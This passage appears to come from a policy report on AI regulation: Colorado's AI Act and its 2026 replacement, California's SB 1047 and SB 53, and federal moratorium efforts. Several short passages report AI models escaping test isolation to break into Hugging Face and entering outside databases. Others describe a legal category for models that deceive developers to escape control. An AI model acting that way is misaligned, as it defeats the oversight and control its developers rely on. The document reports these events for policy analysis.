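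Applicants would have received notice that the retailer was using the tool. A rejected applicant could have asked for the main reasons, corrected wrong data, and appealed to a person where technically feasible. A company that met all these requirements would have had a presumption in its favour if the attorney general accused it of failing to take reasonable care.

The law did not specify how large a difference in pass rates was too large. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's, and under a traditional rule of thumb in American employment law, anything below 80% is a warning sign. An engineer could tell the retailer how to measure the difference, how many applicants it needs for a reliable result, and how removing employment gaps from the score would change who gets interviewed. Whether the retailer must then stop using the tool is a legal and moral question.

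American law already prohibited much of the discrimination in this example. The 2024 law mainly added a requirement that companies look for it. In Casper and colleagues' terms, most of the law was process regulation, and its impact assessment requirement was partly an evidence-seeking rule, although nobody would have had to publish the full results.

### Two attempts at repair

In June 2024 Governor Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, proposed several changes, including a narrower definition of AI and more focus on developers. A 26-member task force worked on the law during the second half of the year. It included four legislators as well as lobbyists, lawyers, consumer advocates and company executives.

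Some members had technical jobs. David Edinger was the state's chief information officer, and Luke Swanson was chief technology officer of Ibotta, a Denver company that offers shoppers cash back. Another member was Matt Scherer, the lawyer who had written about AI regulation in 2016 and who by then worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) also lists presentations from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, from Brown University, and from the state's own technology office. The task force heard from all three kinds of engineer, although company speakers greatly outnumbered independent researchers.

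It still could not agree on the main issues. Members appeared to agree only on a few minor changes. They thought they could agree on which decisions the law should cover and when companies should repeat their impact assessments. But industry and public interest groups still firmly disagreed about the duty of care, the exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees, trade secrets, the right to appeal, and whether companies should get a chance to correct violations before facing a penalty.

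Few of these disputes were technical. An engineer can help decide whether a score that a manager only glances at should count as a "substantial factor". But how much a small business should spend to prevent discrimination, or how much secrecy a developer deserves, depends on whose interests matter more. Better technical advice would not have brought the two groups much closer to agreement.

Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the law on 28 April 2025, about ten days before the legislative session ended. Technology companies and investors immediately criticised it, and it failed on the last day of the session. In August Polis called a special session. Two competing bills failed, mainly because of disagreement over who should be liable when a system discriminated, and the legislature only postponed the law's starting date to 30 June 2026, as Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado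 AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) records.

In October Polis appointed a second group. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025) reports that it had 19 voting members and two non-voting ones, with a professional facilitator and no legislators or lobbyists. Only five members had also served on the first task force, including Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Organisations that employ lobbyists were therefore still represented.

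This second group met in private. Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the members as industry, civil rights and privacy experts, and other accounts add labour groups. None mentions independent engineers, though companies may have sent technical staff. On 17 March 2026 Polis announced that the members had agreed unanimously on a new framework. A larger public group had failed to reach agreement, and this one may have succeeded because its members could make concessions in private. They also had only three months left before the old law was due to start.

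### The lawsuit and the replacement

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 law, arguing, among other things, that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

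The attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court ordered it. The order bars the state from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. It also covers any law passed that session to replace the 2024 law. The wording, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), appears to protect companies permanently from state enforcement over violations during the pause.

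The legislature then passed Senate Bill 26-189 by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. It focuses instead on telling people when automated technology has affected an important decision about them and giving them a way to challenge that decision.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also avoids having to define AI. It covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person. The output must "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The bill excludes tools such as calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets without machine learning. Because the definition doesn't depend on any particular technique, it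 should go out of date slowly.

### The same tool under the 2026 law

The software company in the example would still have to describe the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and tell the retailer about important updates. It would have to keep records for three years. But it would no longer have a general duty to protect applicants from discrimination, or have to explain how it had tested the tool for discrimination.

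The retailer could tell applicants about the tool through a prominent public notice, such as a link on the application page. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and provide a simple way to ask for details, including the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of data the tool used. The applicant could correct factual errors and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer would need the authority to change the decision and could not simply defer to the score.

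If the tool misread a woman's application and recorded a two-year gap when she had been working, these rights would let her correct the dates. They would help her much less if the tool had read the dates correctly and marked her down for them, because the law doesn't require companies to correct scores or predictions. A human reviewer might overrule the score, but a retailer with thousands of applicants might argue that reviewing each rejection was not commercially reasonable.

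The woman could still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. If she won, the court would divide the blame between the retailer and the software company, and neither could use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But to show that the tool disadvantages women as a group, she would need the pass rates of 40% and 24%, which the new law doesn't require anyone to calculate.

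*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, argues that the state gave up important protections, including the duty of care, impact assessments, risk programmes and reports to the attorney general. EPIC also objects that the new law exempts many of the organisations most likely to use such systems. Insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on algorithms generally count as complying, and most health-care organisations are largely exempt except in hiring.

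The hiring example supports EPIC's main complaint. One rejected applicant sees only one decision, so individual notices will rarely expose a pattern across a thousand decisions. EPIC also regrets that people cannot sue companies directly for breaking the new law, but they couldn't under the 2024 law either. The new law is broader than the 2024 law in one respect, because it applies to organisations of any size. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with the size limits in California's rules on automated decisions.

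Supporters of the replacement think that people denied a job or a home mainly need to know why and be able to correct mistakes. Its sponsors say in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that it balances protecting consumers with sparing businesses an onerous burden. Supporters can also argue that companies might have treated impact assessments as paperwork. Nobody knows how well the assessments would have worked, because no company had to complete one under the 2024 law.

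### Where the new law stands

The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then on notices, corrections and human review. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. It also required the department to take public comments and hold at least one hearing. It named consumer advocates, developers, deployers and regulators as people to involve, but did not mention independent researchers.

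The department published a second draft of the rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that businesses needed at least 12 months after the final rules to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw also complained that the department had not estimated the cost of compliance. EPIC told the same hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

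EPIC thought the new law might make some or all of the claims in xAI's lawsuit moot, because it removed many of the disputed provisions. However, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in early October. If the pause lasts into January, companies will have duties that the state cannot enforce.

### What stopped each measure

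Prorogation was the immediate cause of the Canadian bill's death. Brandusescu and Sieber argue that a series of missed opportunities, including the lack of consultation, the department's double role and the neglect of workers' rights, had delayed the bill until it died. Such faults plausibly delayed it, since the minister had to rewrite its central definition midway through the hearings. But Canadian bills can also fail for reasons that have little to do with their drafting. The privacy part of Bill C-27 had followed public consultation and died on the same day, and an earlier version of it had died in 2021 when the government called an election.

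Industry lobbying probably mattered less in Canada. Companies had far better access to the department than civil society groups did, but many of those who wanted to remove the AI part of the bill were campaigners and academics who thought it was too weak. No court considered the bill, so its constitutional problems remained hypothetical.

In Colorado, the rushed drafting of 2024 caused much of the later trouble. On the day the bill became law, the governor already thought it needed changes, and the legislature's task force agreed that several definitions needed work. The 2025 amendment arrived less than two weeks before the session ended, which made these problems harder to fix.

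Industry opposition did more to shape the replacement law. Businesses had objected from the beginning to the duty of care, which the new law omits. But civil rights and labour groups also accepted the working group's framework, so companies did not simply dictate it. Those groups may have preferred a modest law that would last to a stronger one that the legislature might postpone again.

The lawsuit could not have caused the framework, since xAI sued about three weeks after the working group had agreed on it. It may have helped the bill through the legislature, and it would have stopped the state from enforcing the old law on 30 June in any case. The effect of federal pressure is harder to isolate. While the group was still meeting, President Trump singled out Colorado in an executive order, claiming that the state required companies to alter truthful AI outputs. Government Technology notes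 that no Colorado law contained such language. Governor Polis also had his own reasons to seek a narrower law, since he wanted a national approach and had supported a ten-year ban on state AI rules.

Colorado might have avoided much of this by negotiating before it passed anything. The working group needed about five months to agree, so a group that met in the summer of 2023 could in theory have delivered a framework before the 2024 session. But businesses would have had little reason to compromise in 2023, because they could have refused and kept the status quo. By March 2026, they risked a law they disliked taking effect if they didn't compromise.

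Colorado also learned very little about its law from the repeated postponements. Two years of meetings showed what each group would accept, but produced no evidence about how often hiring tools discriminate or what an impact assessment costs. The state could have required assessments from a few large employers in 2025 while it negotiated the rest.

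## California's vetoed bill, its expert report and the law that followed

California came closer than Canada or Colorado to following the advice to wait, ask experts and then legislate. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the most powerful AI models and asked three scholars how the state should govern them. Their group reported in June 2025, and exactly a year after the veto Newsom signed a milder bill from the same senator. Both bills covered only very large models, regardless of how they were used.

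### What the vetoed bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and more than $100 million worth of computing. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

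Before training such a model, a company would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. After training, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If the risk was unreasonable, the company could not have released the model or used it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation.

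The company would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Businesses that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who might be training a covered model. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the penalty could have reached $100 million, or $300 million for a repeat violation.

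### Amendments after technical objections

Several objections concerned models that companies publish for anyone to download and adapt. A developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so the final bill limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controls. Developers also feared being held responsible for what others did to their models. Under the final text, anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model (train it further on new data) would have become the developer responsible for the resulting model.

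The original bill also called for developers to make what Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes as a "positive safety determination". This meant a reasonable belief that a model neither had nor was close to having a hazardous capability, even allowing for later modifications. Nobody knew how to test for every possible modification. The final bill instead required "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. In August 2024, after criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener also removed criminal penalties for false statements and replaced a planned regulatory division with a smaller board.

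After all this, the bill still contained an apparent mistake. It kept the original developer responsible for certain fine-tuned copies of a model, but its definition of those copies can be read as covering only ones that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. The drafters almost certainly meant to include cheaper ones, because stripping the safeguards from a model usually costs a tiny fraction of that. A court might have read the text as they intended, but a careful reader with some knowledge of fine-tuning could have spotted the problem in an afternoon.

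### The split among AI scientists

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, also opposed it.

Ng thought legislators should regulate applications of AI instead of the technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb. LeCun dismissed the fear of catastrophe and expected rules on research to do serious damage. Li worried about universities. The Stanford Daily's *SB 1047 and the enduring tech-policy divide* (2025), an opinion piece by a student, quotes her warning that a kill switch would "further dampen the efforts" of students and researchers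 who already had far less data and computing power than big companies. Hinton and Bengio, writing with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

The Stanford Daily piece blames the bill's faults on legislators who don't understand technology. But it reports that the bill drew heavily on a draft by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher, so Wiener had consulted an expert before introducing the bill, though the critics would have preferred different experts.

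Some people on both sides had money at stake. LeCun's employer opposed the bill, and Li had co-founded a company funded by Andreessen Horowitz, Martin Casado's firm, which also campaigned against it. Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tests AI systems, and gave up his stake after critics pointed out that the company might profit from the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

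Li and Hinton, who had similar standing, would therefore have given a legislator opposite advice. The two camps largely agreed about how the models worked. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, which nobody can estimate from past cases, and about how much inconvenience to open research was worth accepting to lower the risk, which is a question of values. The scientists' advice was more useful on narrower points, such as whether a developer can shut down a copy of a model it no longer controls. Opponents of the bill were right that it cannot, and legislators changed the text.

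### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

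His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

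The objection about small models has merit, as the protein-design model ESM3 shows, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than exempt the largest ones. The objection about settings applies better to hiring or medical software than to the disasters this bill addressed. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it matters little that its developer sold it as a writing assistant.

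### The expert report

Newsom asked Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, to lead the study with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, were among two dozen outside reviewers of the draft. The writers came from universities and the Carnegie Endowment, and none represented an AI company.

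The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They ran no experiments of their own, but took their account of what AI could do from the first *International AI Safety Report*, added newer results, and looked for lessons in the history of other technologies. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with academics, businesses and civil society groups each sending at least a quarter. The final version, published on 17 June, took no position on any particular bill.

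It made five main recommendations:

- Developers should publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, and testing, and about how people use their models.
- Independent researchers should be able to test models without fear of legal action or of losing their accounts.
- The law should protect employees who report dangers, possibly including dangers that break no law.
- Developers should have to report harmful incidents to the government, and users should be able to.
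- Lawmakers should not rely on training computation alone to decide whom a law covers, and should make any threshold easy to change.

The best evidence for the first recommendation came from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclosed. They averaged 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on how they reduced risks and 15 percent on the effects of their models in use. The companies disclosed little, but the scores don't measure whether more disclosure would have made anyone safer.

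The report relied on history for that step. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count the machines on the network, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. By then the insecure design was hard to replace, another example of Collingridge's dilemma. The report also describes how ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company stressed uncertainty in public. It uses this case to argue for independent checks on what companies say about risk.

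Some commenters replied that AI companies already publish far more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did. The report accepts that AI companies may have different motives. Its writers also chose historical cases for their lessons, as the European Environment Agency did, so the cases can't show how often early rules prove unnecessary.

The report also noted that, since the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. The writers thought the evidence of risk from weapons and loss of control had grown even in the three months since their draft.

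### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a short bill in early 2025, Senate Bill 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the report came out, he added rules for the largest AI companies, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, cites the report in its opening findings. It differs from the vetoed bill as follows:

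| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Company publishes its own plan and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No limit on release |
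| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but companies disclose any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents without harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; mostly after harm |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Employees who work on the risks |
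| Largest penalty | 10 percent of training computation cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the threshold | State agency, by yearly regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers | No duties |

The law's provisions on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection follow the report's recommendations. But SB 1047 already had versions of all three, and the report mostly confirmed that they were good ideas. One new requirement reflects concerns raised in the report about models that companies use internally before release. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months.

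The report neither recommended nor argued against a shutdown requirement, a ban on releasing dangerous models or liability for the harm they cause, so its evidence cannot explain why SB 53 left these measures out. The bill more likely omitted them because Newsom had vetoed a bill that contained them.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, lists other provisions that Wiener had narrowed "to address opposition concerns". He removed protection for contractors and independent audits, which were to begin in 2030. He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology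 industry lobbying.

Several of these changes went against the report, which had called independent assessment essential and urged lawmakers to keep thresholds flexible. It had also warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can produce a very capable model. The report and the lobbyists both favored limiting which public safety incidents companies must report. The report had advised starting with a narrow list of harms so that officials would not receive more reports than they could handle, and the committee's analysis records that Wiener limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

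Because of the late changes, the statute defines a critical safety incident in two different ways. The theft of a model that leads only to property damage counts under the whistleblower provisions but not under the reporting provisions, which require a death or injury.

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes gave the law a measured endorsement, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Anthropic supported the bill, while the main technology trade groups either opposed it or wanted further changes.

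### What SB 53 has produced

The law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to publish safety plans and model reports. The leading developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, and the law accepts them in their existing form. The main change is that the attorney general can now sue a large developer that breaks its own plan. This makes the plans more believable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in them.

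The public can see much less of the incident reports. Companies send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes how. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, and the office will publish its first summary in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports the state has received or whether officials have learned anything from them.

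Whistleblower protection is also narrower than it looks, as Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on a company's safety team is protected when reporting a serious danger even if the company has broken no law, but a colleague on another team must rely on older rules that protect reports of illegal conduct. Those rules cover more than they used to, because breaking a published safety plan is now illegal, but they don't help with a danger that the plan failed to mention.

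The law's first public test was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply and that Wiener called this a mistake. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury, or harm from a risk that could seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A fourth covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

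SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

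GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose writers include Cuéllar and Singer from the 2025 report, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It notes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models that exploit unknown software flaws and enter outside databases. But the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI disclosed it, and SB 53 would not have forced a less candid company to do the same.

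### New York and Illinois

Other states soon restored some of what California had dropped. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois went further in July 2026. NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026) reports that it was the first state to require regular independent safety audits. The audits must take place every year, and the auditors may not have a financial conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, although two years earlier OpenAI had opposed a California bill that required yearly audits. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect in January 2027.

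AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's law thus became something of a template. California's legislature also keeps passing AI bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) covers the latest set, on which Newsom finished acting at the end of September. A state that legislates on AI every year can add a missing provision fairly quickly if its governor agrees.

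### What the year bought and what it cost

The delay led to a law that Newsom would sign and that some former opponents could accept. Li, for example, had opposed SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53. The delay may also have spared university researchers and developers of open models some legal uncertainty, since nobody knew what a court would count as reasonable care in training a large model. Companies' published safety plans might help courts settle that question later.

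It is harder to argue that the year produced a better-informed law. The experts learned a lot between the veto and their final report, but nearly all of it was evidence that the risks were growing, and the law that followed, SB 53, was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed. His main objection, that the bill could miss small, dangerous models, applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and exempts companies with lower revenue from most duties.

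The delay meant a year without mandatory safety plans and incident reports, since most of SB 1047's duties would have begun in January 2025. In 2025, few models were large enough for the bill to cover, and no AI catastrophe followed. The bill's audits and its largest penalties would not have started until January 2026, when SB 53 took effect anyway.

Losing the provisions that California gave up during the year may do more harm than the year's delay. An audit in the first half of 2026 might have examined how OpenAI isolated its models during tests, and might or might not have found the weakness that let them reach Hugging Face. The first state-required audits will now take place under the Illinois law, at least a year after California's would have begun.

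## The US Congress and the attempts to freeze state AI laws, 2023 to 2026

Congress began studying AI intensively in 2023, before California or Colorado had drafted their bills. It has since held hearings and closed-door forums and set up a House task force, but it has passed no broad AI statute. Some members also tried to stop the states from legislating in the meantime.

### Hearings, forums and reports

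On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Altman wanted a new federal agency to license the most capable models and test their safety, for example by checking whether a model could copy itself to other computers. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses instead of the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and a critic of the industry, also favoured an agency, but wanted independent scientists to help assess the models.

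Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline of a licensing law that September, but Congress never enacted it. Two years after the hearing, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He may sincerely have changed his mind, but a licensing law based on the 2023 testimony would by then have lost its best-known supporter.

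Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed forums between September and December 2023, with more than 150 guests in all. About half of the 22 guests at the first one ran or had run technology companies, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. The rest included union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few independent researchers, such as Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms. Senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, objected to letting technology billionaires brief senators in private.

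Later forums had more specialised guests. The one on catastrophic risk brought together Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng, who took opposite sides on California's bill the following year. The polygraph study had also brought opposing experts together, but the Office of Technology Assessment had its own analysts to weigh the evidence and publish a conclusion. Schumer's office published the guests' written statements, but senators had to judge for themselves who was right.

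In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap for AI policy. It proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and asked the Senate's committees to look for gaps in existing law, but it contained no bill. Campaign groups complained that it was much vaguer about rules than about money. That was fair, although the senators had deliberately left the rules to committees with more expertise in each field.

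The House set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte, its Republican chair, has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company, and Ted Lieu, its Democratic co-chair, studied computer science. The task force consulted more than 100 experts and reported in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Its members preferred to regulate AI step by step, through the agencies that already oversaw each industry, and did not expect any single law to be final.

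The main AI law Congress passed in the following months was the narrow Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. The act criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it, and victims pushed for it by describing what had happened to them.

A related bill would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records that the Senate passed it in January 2026, but by August it had not become law. A bill against deceptive AI-made videos of election candidates had been introduced but had not advanced.

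By the end of 2024 Congress had done much of what advocates of waiting recommend. It had consulted company engineers and independent researchers, and some of the members leading its work on AI understood the technology well. But it had not set a date or event that would end the wait. President Biden had meanwhile issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

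### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It made exceptions for laws that treated AI like other technology, such as ordinary consumer protection law, and for laws that made AI easier to deploy.

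The main argument for the moratorium was that it would give Congress time to write a national set of rules. State legislators had introduced about 1,000 AI bills that year, and supporters feared that companies would face 50 conflicting sets of rules first. Small companies would have suffered most, since they have fewer lawyers. Obernolte was a leading supporter, and his task force had already raised preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, as a question for Congress.

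A delay is useful if somebody uses the time, but the moratorium set no federal standard, no deadline for writing one, and no reporting requirement for companies. In the earlier worked example, it would have prolonged the wait without raising *q*, the chance that the legislature learns what it needs. It would probably have lowered *q*, because Congress can learn from how state laws work only if states can enforce them. Companies that benefited from the freeze would also have had ten years to get used to it, and a reason to oppose any federal law that replaced it. Dickinson and Frazier's warning that statutes are sticky also applies to a statute that forbids regulation.

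Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June 2025 that a ten-year freeze was far too long for a technology changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in ten years. The trend probably won't hold that long, but no one could say what AI the states would be forbidden to regulate in 2035, so a shorter freeze might have been easier to defend.

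Ron De Jesus complained in an opinion piece for the IAPP that Congress had drafted the moratorium with little technical advice. He gave no evidence about who had been consulted, but he did cite a general shortage of expertise, saying that the staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016. The timetable supports his complaint better. The committee that drafted the moratorium published the text on a Sunday night and met to vote on it two days later. The House passed the whole bill by one vote on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had.

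The definitions were also too broad. An "automated decision system" included any process based on statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a decision. This would have covered many decades-old credit scores and insurance formulas. The European Commission's first definition of AI had nearly the same fault. But better definitions would not have satisfied most opponents, who objected to any freeze on state laws. Obernolte supported the moratorium even though he understood the technology.

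Senate budget rules required the provision to affect federal spending, so Cruz made it a condition on money for broadband networks. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for children's online safety. The exceptions did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child safety groups thought companies would use this wording to challenge the laws in court. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later.

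Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Fewer senators opposed the idea than the vote suggests, because supporters, including Cruz, joined the majority once they knew they had lost. Republican governors and attorneys general had also campaigned against the moratorium, so Republicans could not treat it as a dispute with Democratic states.

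### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters tried again in the autumn by proposing to add a freeze to the annual defence bill. When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order put pressure on the states instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some of their federal broadband money.

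The order also directed the president's advisers to propose a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety or state governments' own purchases of AI. The administration thereby conceded that the dispute needed an act of Congress. The Justice Department intervened against Colorado's law four months after the order.

The order added uncertainty for companies. A company in Colorado could not safely ignore the state's law, since a court might uphold it, but any money it spent on complying might be wasted. The moratorium's supporters had wanted to spare companies this kind of uncertainty.

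### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and two more members from each party published a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use them. Colorado's rules on hiring tools would therefore probably have survived, while a California law that makes developers summarise their training data would not.

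In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans, explain how they judged whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, and describe how they would handle serious incidents. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the new federal standards, although nothing in the draft distinguished this from preemption. According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), the draft would also have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing group. A later president could then not have closed it by executive order.

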